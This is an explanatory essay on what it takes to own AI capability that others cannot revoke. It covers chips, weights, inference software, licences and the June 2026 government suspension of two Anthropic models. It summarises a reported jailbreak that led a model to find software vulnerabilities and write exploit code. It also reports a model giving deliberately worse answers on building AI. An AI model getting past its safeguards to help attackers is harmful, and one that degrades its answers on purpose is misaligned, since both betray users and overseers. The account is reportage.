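# Owning AI capability that cannot be revoked: chips, model weights, software and research as a basis for power

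## Renting AI and owning it

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, the model weights. Developers set the weights through training, in which they run enormous quantities of text, images or other data through the model and adjust the numbers until the outputs improve. Using the finished model to get an answer is called inference, and a single answer costs a tiny fraction of what training did. A leading developer may spend months and a great deal of money training one set of weights, then run inference on it for millions of customers.

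Most of those customers rent the use of a model and never possess its weights. A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic keeps the weights on machines it controls and sells access to them, either through an app like ChatGPT or through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's own software send requests and receive replies. This is called hosted access. The alternative is to hold a copy of the weights and run it on one's own hardware. The two can feel much alike while the service works, but if the provider, or a government with authority over it, decides to stop the service, the renter loses the capability that day, while the owner may keep it. This raises the question of what it would take to hold AI capability that no one else can take away, and what economic and political power that would bring.

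### Whose machine does the work

When a translator in Lyon pastes a contract into a chat window, her browser sends the text to the provider's servers, which may be in another country. Software there checks whether she has paid, whether she has used up her allowance and whether the provider serves France. It may also run the text through a classifier, a smaller AI system that flags requests the provider does not want to serve. The text reaches the model's weights only after these checks. The provider's chips then compute a reply, and the servers send it back. The user in such an exchange never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out.

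The provider can block the translator at any of these steps. So can the company that owns the data centre, if the provider rents machines there, and any state whose law binds either of them. Her own power over the arrangement is to stop paying.

Now suppose that she uses an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download. She saves the files to her computer, loads them with a suitable program and types her request. The text never leaves her computer, and she could disconnect from the internet before typing it. People do this on ordinary equipment. In November 2026, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) wrote about running Qwen 3.8 27B on his laptop. Qwen is a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and "27B" stands for 27 billion weights.

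She gets this independence by accepting a less capable model, since a laptop has room only for a fairly small one. A bigger machine would not let her run one of Anthropic's Claude models, because Anthropic does not publish their weights. Many businesses take a middle course and run downloaded open weights on rented cloud servers. The model's developer then cannot cut off their access, but the cloud company still can.

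### What an owner has to own

Four kinds of asset go into a working AI capability, and a different set of outsiders has influence over each.

Chips do the arithmetic that produces a model's output. A model of Qwen's size needs tens of billions of multiplications for every word or so, and only specialised processors, most famously Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), do that at a useful speed for the largest models. The chips need enough memory to hold the weights, networks to connect them and a lot of electricity. Together, this equipment is called compute. A chip in a locked room is hard to take away from a distance, but its owner cannot copy it and must go back to a manufacturer when it wears out.

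A model's weights are files of numbers that store what it learned in training. Together with the architecture (the plan for combining those numbers), they make up the entire working model. Copying them costs almost nothing, so anyone with one copy can make more and keep them in different buildings. A developer who has published weights can take down the download page but cannot delete the copies other people have saved. However, somebody who saves a model this year will still have the same model in three years, when everyone else may be using newer ones.

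Running model weights on chips requires an inference stack, which consists of firmware on the chip, a driver that lets the operating system control the chip, libraries of mathematical routines, and a serving program that loads the weights and handles requests. Several companies and volunteer projects usually write these layers. A fault in any layer can stop the model from producing output, even if the owner's chips and weights are intact.

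Research and know-how come last because a holder can manage without them for a while. Published papers explain how models work and how to train and adapt them, and no one can revoke that knowledge once it is public. But papers leave out some things that people learn mostly by practice, such as which settings fail and how to rescue a training run that has gone wrong, and the people who know these things can resign. Without them, an organisation can keep running the model it has but may struggle to repair it, adapt it or build its successor.

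### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The clearest case so far of renters suddenly losing access to a model came in June 2026. Anthropic released two versions of its newest system on 9 June, and three days later neither was available. Claude Fable 5 had gone to the general public, with strong safeguards against use in hacking. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, had gone to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

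The trigger was a report from researchers at Amazon. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards (a "jailbreak") so that it identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit one. Accounts differ on what happened next between the company and the government. An unnamed source quoted in *Trump administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to remove AI models* (Demir, 2026) said that officials telephoned at 1 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, cited a national security threat without details, and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the models. The source also said that the government had already tested and cleared them. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration says that Amazon had raised its concerns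 and Anthropic failed to respond seriously.

The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In it, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend all access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter was an "is informed" notice, a US export control tool the department uses to tell one company, confidentially and in writing, that it now needs a licence for a given transaction. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls it the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) describes the controls as the government's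 most significant step to date to restrict access to advanced AI.

The directive concerned foreigners, but it also cut off Americans. It took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify a user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer. A login check would not have been enough. As Greenberg Traurig noted, businesses had built the models into internal tools, sales platforms and automated agents, and a request from such a system carries no information about the citizenship of the employee behind it.

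Willison, the programmer who ran Qwen on his laptop, also recorded the moment he lost access to Fable 5. His *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute. The thirty-sixth attempt got a reply. The next, at 9:59 p.m. Eastern time, returned an error message that the model was unavailable and that he should use Opus 4.8. Service had ended a little over four and a half hours after the letter arrived. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, and their access could be ended without visiting, notifying or suing any of them.

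Opus 4.8 was an older and less capable Anthropic model, and the order did not affect it or the company's other models. Customers lost only the difference between Fable 5 and the next best alternative they could get. That loss may have been slight for routine work, but it was presumably a good deal larger for a security team that relied on Mythos 5 to find flaws before attackers did.

The gain in safety from the government's action is harder to judge. Anthropic later tried the reported technique on other systems and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and a different jailbreak might still have unlocked more. But if the tests are right, the ability shown in the Amazon report was still available from other suppliers, which were not bound by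 the letter to Anthropic.

The order's legal basis was also weak. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil can count as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review doubts that answering a prompt releases anything, because the Commerce Department has traditionally used the word only for handing over the technology itself, such as source code, and has classed cloud computing as a service outside these regulations. The department also cited a provision on military-intelligence users from certain countries, which fits badly with a ban on all foreigners. One customer company sued on 23 June. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. Even renters with a strong legal argument could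 not use Fable 5 that month while the dispute continued.

The government restored access in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, put the list at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Axios reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed under control until 30 June, when he lifted the controls on both models, and it returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud had to wait a little longer because they depended on the cloud provider as well as Anthropic.

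In exchange for the lifting of export controls, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on releasing future models and report malicious activity, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. Deccan Herald's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models* quotes Lutnick reserving the right to revisit the decision if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) notes that some European lawmakers were by then speaking of a "kill switch".

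### How hosted access ordinarily ends

Government orders of this sort are rare. Renters far more often lose a model because the provider makes a business decision, most routinely to retire it. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave fifteen days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o, which had a devoted following, and several other models from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models offered most of what people liked about GPT-4o and that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. OpenAI had withdrawn the model once before, during the release of GPT-5, but restored it after complaints. This time, Quartz (2026) reported, users started petitions, but OpenAI went ahead.

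OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that existing conversations would continue on newer models by default, that some business and education customers could keep GPT-4o inside their custom assistants until 3 April, and that developers could still reach it through the API. So the weights still existed and ran on somebody's machines, but ChatGPT subscribers could no longer use them. The provider also sets the notice period, which varies. The Decoder reported thirty days for GPT-4.5, which was to leave ChatGPT on 27 June, and ninety for o3, which was to follow on 26 August. By contrast, someone who had downloaded an open-weight model in January could have kept using it however unpopular it became.

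A provider can also leave the model in place and change the terms. The Fable 5 that returned in July was a somewhat different product from the one that vanished in June. Anthropic had added a classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, and it conceded that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Blocked requests went to Opus 4.8. Subscribers could at first spend up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5, but after a short introductory period, which Anthropic extended to 12 July, they were to pay for it through separate credits. Since the model's launch, Anthropic had also kept customers' data for 30 days as a condition of use. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that the June version already gave deliberately worse answers to questions about how to build powerful AI models.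 A renter may therefore have access to a model but not to its full help in building a replacement.

Account closure affects only one customer. A provider may close an account over an unpaid bill, a breach of its usage rules or suspected fraud, sometimes by mistake. A customer who has built a business on the API can lose it this way even if the model, the price and the law stay the same.

Providers also choose which countries they serve and can drop one because of sanctions, local regulation or commercial judgement. A firm with offices in several countries may then find that only some of its staff can work as before. Customers may also be denied access to a new model from the start. In June 2026 OpenAI held back the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request and limited it to a small group of vetted partners, so most of its customers had to wait for a model that already existed.

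A business can limit the damage from most of these disruptions by keeping accounts with two or three providers, and for many purposes that is sensible. It helps less against a government that has authority over all of the providers. What chips, weights, software and skilled people would someone need to have so that a letter from the Commerce Department, a model retirement or a price change would not affect their work?

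## What it means that a capability cannot be revoked

Owning chips, model weights, software or research does not guarantee that nobody can take them away. Lawyers who have tried to define ownership exactly have found that it protects the owner against some people but leaves others free to take the thing.

### Safe from whom

Hohfeld (1913), in *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning*, complained that judges used the word "right" for four different legal relations. For example, a landowner has a claim that his neighbour stay off the land, so the neighbour has a duty to stay off. The landowner has a privilege of walking on the land, because he has no duty to stay off it. He has a power to sell it, because he can choose to change who owns it. He also has an immunity against the neighbour, because the neighbour has no power to sell it.

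To revoke something is to use a power, so a person who wants to be safe from revocation wants an immunity. In Hohfeld's scheme, an immunity always holds against a particular person. If the landowner loses a lawsuit and does not pay, a court can authorise a sheriff to sell the land. The landowner is still immune against his neighbour, but he now has a liability towards the sheriff, which is Hohfeld's term for being exposed to someone else's power. Whether the land is safe therefore depends on who is trying to take it and, because some parcels may be exempt from the sale, on which parcel they want.

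Hohfeld also warned against confusing legal powers with physical ones, and the difference matters a great deal for AI. An option is a binding promise to keep an offer open for a fixed time. The scholar Christopher Langdell had argued that an irrevocable offer was legally impossible. Hohfeld replied that an option gives its buyer a power to conclude the contract, and that the seller has no legal power to extinguish it. But this protects only a legal relation. If a cloud company sells an irrevocable option on a year of computing and then scraps the machines, the customer can sue for damages but still has no computing.

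A permission can give its holder even less, because others may remain free to stop him from using it. In another of Hohfeld's examples, the owners of a shrimp salad tell a man that he may eat it if he can, but that they do not promise to keep out of his way. He wrongs nobody by eating the salad, and an owner who holds on to the dish does not wrong him. A licence to use an AI model may likewise free the user from any duty not to run the weights, but oblige nobody to supply a copy, a key or a repair.

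In his essay "Ownership" (1961), the Oxford lawyer Tony Honoré asked more broadly what full ownership consists of in a mature legal system. *Editorial introduction to ‘Ownership’ by A. M. Honoré (1961)* (Hodgson, 2012) describes him as internationally known for his work on the subject. Honoré listed eleven "incidents" of ownership. An owner has the rights to possess, use and manage the thing, to take its income and to consume or dispose of its capital. Ownership has no expiry date, passes to heirs, and becomes full again when a lesser interest, such as a lease, ends. Owners also have a right to security, which Honoré explained as an immunity from expropriation. They can expect to remain owners for as long as they wish, provided they stay solvent.

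Two items on the list are burdens. Creditors can have the property seized for the owner's debts, and the owner may not use it to harm others. Honoré added that the right to security is compatible with a state power to expropriate. If a firm owns a server holding a copy of an open-weight model, no competitor can lawfully take the server, but a creditor with a judgment can have a bailiff seize it, and the state can requisition it, usually for compensation. A court can also forbid a harmful use of the model without taking the server, so the firm loses the capability but keeps the property.

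Legal ownership is therefore never absolutely irrevocable. Clever drafting does not help, because the courts that enforce the contract also issue the writs.

Consumer law has come closer to a usable test, in a dispute about films and e-books. The technology writer Molly White, in *We need to talk about digital ownership*, asks anyone who promises "ownership" online to state which rights they mean, and lists ongoing access, availability and resale for buyers. California's law deals with access. Under the California Business and Professions Code's *Section 17500.6* (2024), sellers of digital goods may not use words like "buy" unless they make it clear that the customer is getting a licence. The rule does not apply to goods that the seller "cannot revoke access to after the transaction", such as a permanent download that works without the internet. Baker McKenzie's *Do you sell digital goods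 to consumers?* notes that most sellers want some right to cut off access, for instance when they stop supporting a product. Morgan Lewis' *California Becomes First State to Pass Law Targeting Advertising of Digital Media* (2024) adds that an e-book retailer can cut off access at any time if the buyer has no permanent offline copy.

California's test is rightly based on what the seller can do, but it covers only the seller and allows only two answers, revocable or not. AI capability depends on many parties, and when one withdraws, the holder often loses part of the capability or loses it slowly.

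### A measure of what is left

The following working definition is not an established term, and none of these authors proposed it. Let C(0) be the AI capability that a holder has today. Let C(t) be what the holder can still use t months after some party A stops cooperating, while everyone else carries on as before. The retained capability is

R(t) = C(t) / C(0).

The capability is irrevocable against A over a period T if R(t) stays above a stated level throughout T. "Stops cooperating" includes refusing to deal as well as hostile acts, such as an order or a seizure.

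Consider a firm that does 70% of its AI work through a hosted provider and 30% on a local server. The server has ten chips and is always busy. One chip fails every six months, and in normal times the firm buys a replacement. Its retained capability depends on who withdraws:

| Who stops cooperating | At once | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hosted provider | 30% | 30% | 30% |
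| The chip maker | 100% | 94% | 88% |
| A government with authority over both | 30% | 24% | 18% |

If the provider withdraws, the firm can still replace broken chips, so it keeps its 30%. If only the chip maker withdraws, the hosted service continues and the local server slowly loses capacity. If a government orders both companies to withdraw, the firm suffers both losses. If the firm needs a quarter of its AI work to stay in business, its capability is irrevocable against the provider for the full two years, but against the government for just under one year, because the second chip failure takes it from 27% to 24%. If it needs half, the provider can revoke its capability immediately.

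The firm could raise these figures without buying more chips. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for advanced AI, recommends that organisations use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different countries, and keep one open-weight model as a fallback. A repeat of the June 2026 suspension would then, in the paper's words, "degrade capability rather than remove it". If a second supplier could take over half of the hosted work, the firm would keep 65% when its main provider left.

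The holder decides what counts as capability, and that choice can change the result completely. The 30% on the local server may consist of routine summaries that bring in 5% of the firm's income. In the June suspension, customers of Claude Fable 5 lost all the capability that model gave them, but many of them probably lost little of their total AI capability. The word "throughout" also matters, because a hospital that relies on a model to read scans cannot average out a three-week gap over the year, though a research group may hardly notice one.

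R(t) also compares the holder only with its own past, so a firm still scores 100% when competitors' models have made its own outdated.

*Sovereign AI* (2025) proposes a different measure, an index of AI sovereignty, meaning a state's ability to develop, run and govern AI without foreign consent. The index scores a country from 0 to 1 on each of four "pillars", one of which is data, and takes a weighted sum of the scores. This helps a planner divide a budget, but it is a poor measure of whether a capability can be revoked, because the parts of a working AI system do not substitute for each other. With equal weights, a country that scores 1 on three pillars and 0 on the fourth gets 0.75, yet if the 0 is for chips, it may be unable to run anything at all. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of the literature on AI sovereignty, warns that any single score would hide the differences between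 the claims people make under that name. The same warning applies to R(t) if someone quotes a figure without the party, the period and the unit.

### How capability goes, and how fast

Legal revocation depends on obedience, because a court, regulator or licensor changes what someone may do, and someone then has to carry out the change. Lawsuits take months or years, but an urgent order can bind on the day it arrives. The Fable 5 order worked within hours because Anthropic could carry it out on its own machines. If the government had sent the same letter to a thousand people with the weights at home, each of them would have had to decide whether to comply.

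Technical revocation happens when someone who controls an account, a key or a piece of software changes a setting. With hosted access this takes seconds. A program that contacts its vendor only at startup, or once a month, keeps working until the next contact. Some chips may also let outsiders restrict them remotely. Developers may not keep to the minimum notice periods they publish. The consultancy Thoughtworks reports that one leading developer gave 92 days' notice that it would shut down two model families in January 2027, although its stated minimum was six months. Customers who had adapted those models with their own data would also lose the adapted versions.

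Physical revocation means seizure, theft, destruction or cutting the power. It takes minutes once somebody reaches the machine, but reaching it takes longer, because they have to know where it is and usually need a warrant or a willingness to break the law. Physical revocation also works only one building at a time. A holder who keeps copies of the weights elsewhere will still have the weights afterwards, but can still lose the chips.

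A capability can be lost gradually without anyone acting to take it away. Over months or years, parts wear out, nobody fixes newly discovered security holes, new software drops support for old chips, and the people who understood the system leave. Thoughtworks lists retiring hardware that can no longer run the current model as a routine part of running AI on one's own equipment. The holder has time to buy spares or find another supplier if somebody notices the decline early enough.

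These kinds of revocation often occur together. A government order takes effect very quickly when the holder's supplier has an off switch, but slowly when the government cannot reach the holder's machines, so a technical weakness also worsens the holder's legal position.

### Possession, title and other near relations

Irrevocability is different from possession, though the two are easy to confuse. If a machine needs a key from its vendor every morning, the vendor controls it even though someone else possesses it. A charity that possesses no machines but has contracts with suppliers in three countries may keep most of its capability if any one of them leaves.

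Legal title is also a weak guarantee that a capability cannot be revoked. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) distinguishes legal sovereignty (formal control over ownership, jurisdiction and access) from operational sovereignty (the ability to observe, decide, validate and act across the whole system). A ministry could own every rack in a national data centre yet be unable to restart it without a foreign contractor's password. Hohfeld's analysis of escrow also shows the limits of title. In an escrow, a seller gives a deed to a third party to hold until the buyer meets certain conditions. The seller still has legal title, but the buyer already has an irrevocable power to end it by meeting those conditions.

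Openness helps only those who have saved a copy. A firm that downloads an open-weight model from a website each time it starts its servers can lose the model when the page disappears. No other developer can revoke a model that a company trained itself, even if the model is secret. *Open Source Is Not a Virtue*, by the company Mozilla.ai, argues that users of open software can keep operating it when one company changes its priorities. Mozilla.ai is promoting its own open program, which routes requests to different AI models. The claim is right about the program but does not cover the models behind it, and a router is of little use if every hosted model it connects to has gone.

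A country does not have to be self-sufficient for its AI capability to be irrevocable. If it has five years' worth of spare chips and people who can install them, it does not need a chip factory to be safe for those five years. *Sovereign AI* accepts some dependencies as inevitable and recommends "managed interdependence", which is consistent with a definition of irrevocability that has a time limit. Self-sufficiency also does not protect everyone in the country, because a domestic AI industry may free the state from foreign suppliers but leave citizens fully exposed to the state.

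Exclusivity is the power to keep others from having the same capability, and it matters most for making money. Everyone who saved a copy of a published model holds it about as securely as anyone can, but none of them can stop the others from using it. The developer cannot recall the copies, so it has permanently given up exclusivity.

A holder can also lose the freedom to use something but keep the right to exclude others from it, because the two are separate. During the suspension, Anthropic still had the weights of Fable 5 and could keep everyone else from copying them, but it could not offer the model to the public. Hohfeld imagined the owner of the shrimp salad promising a man called Y never to eat it. The owner has then given up the freedom to eat the salad as far as Y is concerned, but can still insist that Y leave it alone.

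### Four hard cases

**Leaked weights.** Suppose a developer's secret weights leak and a stranger saves them. The stranger has no title to them and, in Hohfeld's terms, probably no privilege of using them, but the developer has no technical means of reaching the files. If the stranger is a hobbyist who runs the model quietly at home, R(t) against the developer is close to 100% for as long as the computer lasts. A listed company with the same files is in a much weaker position because the developer can find it and sue. The company might keep using the model in secret, but it could not sell a service based on it for long.

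**Encrypted weights in the customer's own building.** Banks, hospitals and ministries often want to run a leading model on their own premises, but developers do not want to hand over the weights. Confidential computing is a compromise in which the customer's machine decrypts and runs the model inside a sealed area that even the machine's administrator cannot read. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* explains that a separate service, called a key broker, holds the decryption key and releases it only to a machine that has proved its integrity. To provide that proof, the machine signs a report on its hardware and software when it starts, using a secret key built into each graphics processor at the factory. A remote service then checks the report against a reference.

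According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, this check typically happens once, at startup. If the vendor then refuses to release any more keys, the model keeps running until the next restart, so R(t) is 100% until the restart and 0 afterwards. A customer who restarts the machine every month to install security updates can keep using the model for a month at most, and a power cut could end that use at any time.

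Developers may soon have finer control. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes a scheme from the company OPAQUE that lets a developer set conditions for decryption and withdraw access later if those conditions change. An OPAQUE executive said that it "protects the model from the customer". The scheme is at an early stage, and its 91 public tests use synthetic evidence and skip the cryptographic check of the graphics processor. Physical attacks on confidential computing chips are also possible, and a signature can be valid even if an attacker has extracted the signing key. A customer who is skilled enough might therefore get the weights out, and would then be in the same position as the stranger with the leaked files.

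An air-gapped machine has no connection to outside networks, so nobody can send it a command to switch off. The cloud company Cirrascale offers Google's Gemini models on customers' premises in this form, whereas Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* describes a connected version on "Google-managed hardware". VentureBeat's report *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* quotes a supplier who says that the air-gapped machine still turns itself off if it detects tampering, loses the model and has to go back to a vendor. The machine must also reconnect briefly to receive a new version of Gemini. An air gap therefore protects the buyer well against sudden remote revocation but much less against gradual loss. Before signing, the buyer should find out whether the machine can restart after a power failure without anyone's help.

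Many firms buy their own servers and rent space, power and cooling for them in a data centre. The landlord can cut the power or lock the door, so R(t) against the landlord may fall to zero within minutes. Because the firm owns the machines, it can claim them back, unless the contract lets the landlord keep them as security for unpaid rent. If recovering and moving them takes two months, R(t) is 0 for those two months and 100% afterwards. The capability is revocable, since R(t) did not stay above zero throughout the period, but the firm loses far less than a customer of a hosted model, who has no machines to recover. A second copy of the weights and a small server elsewhere would preserve some capability during the two months.

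A company buys a perpetual licence for software that runs AI models, and the program contacts the vendor's server every thirty days to confirm that the licence is genuine. The vendor has no legal power to end the licence, but the program will stop working within thirty days if the server shuts down. This can happen even if the vendor means no harm, for example if it goes bankrupt. The buyer may then have a good legal claim but be unable to collect, because the vendor has no money. California's exemption would presumably not cover such a product, because it requires that the customer can use the download without an internet connection.

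The remedy is to remove the check, or to have a third party hold an offline activation file in escrow and release it if the vendor disappears. With escrow, the buyer depends on the escrow agent and has to work out R(t) against the agent as well.

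## Model weights as property

A downloaded file of model weights doesn't have to check in with a vendor, whereas some software must do so every thirty days. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, also called parameters, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). At one byte per weight, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive.

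Every copy of a model's weights is as good as the first, and a holder can prove this with a cryptographic hash, a short code that a program computes from the whole file and that changes if any number in the file does. Uren (2026) reports in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* that the delivery company DoorDash told congressional investigators it checks its model files this way and accepts only secure file formats. The format matters because some older ones can carry program code that runs when somebody opens the file, while a file that holds only numbers cannot contact its developer, expire or delete itself.

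A developer can do little to take back model weights once it has published them. In April 2024 a Microsoft research team released a model called WizardLM-2, then withdrew it within about a day because the team had skipped a required test for toxic output. Other people had already saved the files and soon put them back online. Even Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter defending open release, concedes that published weights "are beyond the original developer's control".

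### What a copy allows

The holder of a copy can run the model, pass it on and change it. The usual way to change it is fine-tuning, which continues the training on a much smaller set of examples to teach the model a style, subject or task. Anysphere, the company behind the programming tool Cursor, built a proprietary coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Uren. Anysphere cannot stop others from using Kimi K2.5, but it can keep its own version secret, so a company can build an exclusive asset from a model that is available to everyone.

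Governments also build on existing open-weight models. Rakuten AI 3.0, which received some public money and was launched as Japan's largest model, turned out to be built on the Chinese model DeepSeek V3, and Singapore's Sea-Lion is built on Alibaba's Qwen, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Such reliance is common. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 language-model projects that disclose their method, 19 started from an existing open-weight model, 17 trained a model from scratch and four did both.

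A copy of a model's weights is not enough to rebuild the model. Most Chinese developers publish weights and architecture but withhold the training data, the steps that prepared it and the training code, as the newsletter ChinaTalk (2026) points out. Suppose a hospital finds that its model learned outdated drug doses. It can fine-tune the model on the correct doses and test whether the correction holds, but it cannot find the documents that contained the wrong ones, remove them and train again. A few developers, including the American institute Ai2 with its OLMo models, do publish everything, so the main obstacle to rebuilding their models is the cost of compute. Holders of other models have to wait for the developer's next release, and their copies meanwhile fall behind the newest systems.

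### What the licences promise

Most published weights come with a licence, and licences differ in whether the developer can end them. Alibaba has released many Qwen models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. Under it, each contributor gives the user a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" copyright licence. The patent licence is also irrevocable, except that it ends for a user who sues claiming that the work infringes a patent. Anyone who redistributes the model must pass on the licence text and certain notices, but a firm that only runs the model on its own machines has almost no conditions to breach.

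An "irrevocable" license still protects users less than it seems to. A licensor can grant only rights it has, so an Apache license that a stranger attaches to leaked weights gives users no rights. The license also covers only the version released under it, so Alibaba can publish one Qwen model under Apache and keep the next one private.

The shorter MIT licence, which DeepSeek chose for its R1 model in January 2025, grants permission to use, copy, modify and sell the model "without restriction", but does not state how long the permission lasts or whether the developer may withdraw it. American law often lets someone who gives permission for free take it back. Users have two good arguments against this. The first is that the developer received something in return, such as reputation, improvements and customers. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a case about software for model railways, a US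 appeals court recognised that open-source licensing brings its creators economic benefits, although it did not have to decide whether they could revoke a licence. The second is estoppel, the rule that a person who invites others to rely on a promise may not go back on it to their harm. A court would probably side with a company that had built a product on an MIT-licensed model, but the company's lawyers would have to argue that the permission was irrevocable, which the Apache licence states explicitly.

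Meta may terminate a user's Llama licence if the user breaches any of its terms, which include an acceptable use policy, and the user must then stop using the model and delete it. A user who sues Meta claiming that Llama infringes their intellectual property also loses the licence. Companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model was released need separate permission, and the Llama 4 terms withhold the licence from companies based in the European Union, though not from people who use products containing the model. Meta cannot end a compliant user's licence at will, but the user must keep complying with Meta's policy for as long as they use the model.

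### Whether anyone owns the numbers

All three licences assume that the developer holds a copyright in the weights, which is uncertain. Copyright protects original expression by a human author. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a dispute about a telephone directory, the US Supreme Court held that hard work without some creativity does not earn copyright. Developers can argue that they made creative choices about data, architecture and training settings. They can also argue that weights resemble compiled machine code, which copyright protects. The counterargument is that a programmer decides line by line what a program will do, but an optimisation procedure found the 2.8 trillion numbers in Kimi K3. No person chose any of them, and the procedure's designers could not have predicted them. The counterargument looks stronger, but courts have not settled the matter.

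European law also gives a special right to those who invest heavily in a database. But the European Court of Justice ruled in 2004, in a case about horse-racing fixtures, that only money spent on collecting, checking or presenting existing data counts, not money spent on creating data. Training creates the weights, so this right probably does not cover them either.

If copyright does not cover model weights, a licence to use them is only a contract and binds only those who agreed to it. If a Llama user gave the files to a friend who never accepted Meta's terms, Meta could sue the user for breach but would have little basis for suing the friend. The uncertainty about copyright therefore favours people who hold copies over developers who want exclusivity. Trade secret law helps a developer against thieves and those who knowingly receive stolen files, but only while the weights remain secret.

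The writers, musicians and photographers whose work went into the training data did not sign any of these licences and can bring their own claims. In November 2025, in a case brought by the music-rights society GEMA against OpenAI, a Munich court held that song lyrics a model had memorised counted as copies inside it. The same month, in Getty Images' case against Stability AI, London's High Court held that weights which do not store the pictures used in training are not an infringing copy. Both were first-instance rulings. If the Munich view prevails, a German publisher might get a court order against a company that runs an Apache-licensed model, and the company could not rely on Alibaba's promise never to revoke the licence as a defence.

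### The LLaMA leak

Meta tested the reach of copyright claims in 2023. In February it announced LLaMA, a family of four models with up to 65 billion weights, and offered the files to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later someone posted them on the message board 4chan through BitTorrent, a system in which users' computers send each other pieces of a file, so there is no central server to shut down.

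Meta responded to the leak with takedown notices. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, an American website that promptly removes material after a copyright complaint avoids liability for it, so most sites comply without asking a court whether the complaint is valid. GitHub, a code-hosting site, took down a program that downloaded the leaked weights, for example. The notices made the files harder for beginners to find but did not affect copies people already had on their own disks. Within days of the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, free software that ran the smaller models on a laptop.

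In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 with permission for most commercial uses. A company that wanted to sell a product had good reason to wait for this release because, although the leaked files would have worked just as well, a customer's lawyer would have asked where they came from.

### Who obeys an order to delete

American regulators have made companies destroy models, which goes further than a takedown notice. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, settled with Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app. The commission had accused the company of misleading users about facial recognition. Everalbum had to delete certain photos and the face-recognition models it had built from users' photos. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, accepted a similar order over data it had collected from children. In December 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite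 Aid agreed to delete images from its shop cameras and the algorithms developed from them, and to tell third parties to do the same.

These orders work because the FTC knows who has the model, can demand proof of deletion and can seek penalties from a company that lies. None of the three orders involved weights that the public had downloaded. A similar order against the developer of a popular open-weight model would require it to delete its own copy, but thousands of others would remain.

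The law therefore affects people with identical files differently. If a court ruled that a model was unlawful to use, a bank would probably remove the files that week. Its regulator can ask for a list of its software, auditors check the list, and employees may report a false one. The bank's licence to operate is also worth far more than any model. A hospital would do the same, for fear of its insurer as much as the court. An anonymous user at home, like the hobbyist with leaked weights, could ignore the ruling.

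The congressional inquiry that Uren describes encountered this difference. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere gave investigators written submissions, documents and briefings about the Chinese models they used. For everyone else, the investigators looked at billing data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models. They warned that the data could "drastically understate" the true use, since running a model on private machines creates no billing record. A legal recall would first remove the model from the users who are easiest to hold to account.

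A bank can still improve its position by choosing models under Apache or MIT licences and keeping the licence text and hash from the day it downloads them.

### Attempts to keep a hold on distributed weights

Some researchers want developers to be able to publish weights and still control them. In *OML*, Cheng and colleagues (2024) proposed models that would be "open, monetizable, and loyal". Anyone could download one and run it locally, but it would give useful answers only if the developer permitted each request, and the developer could sell or refuse that permission.

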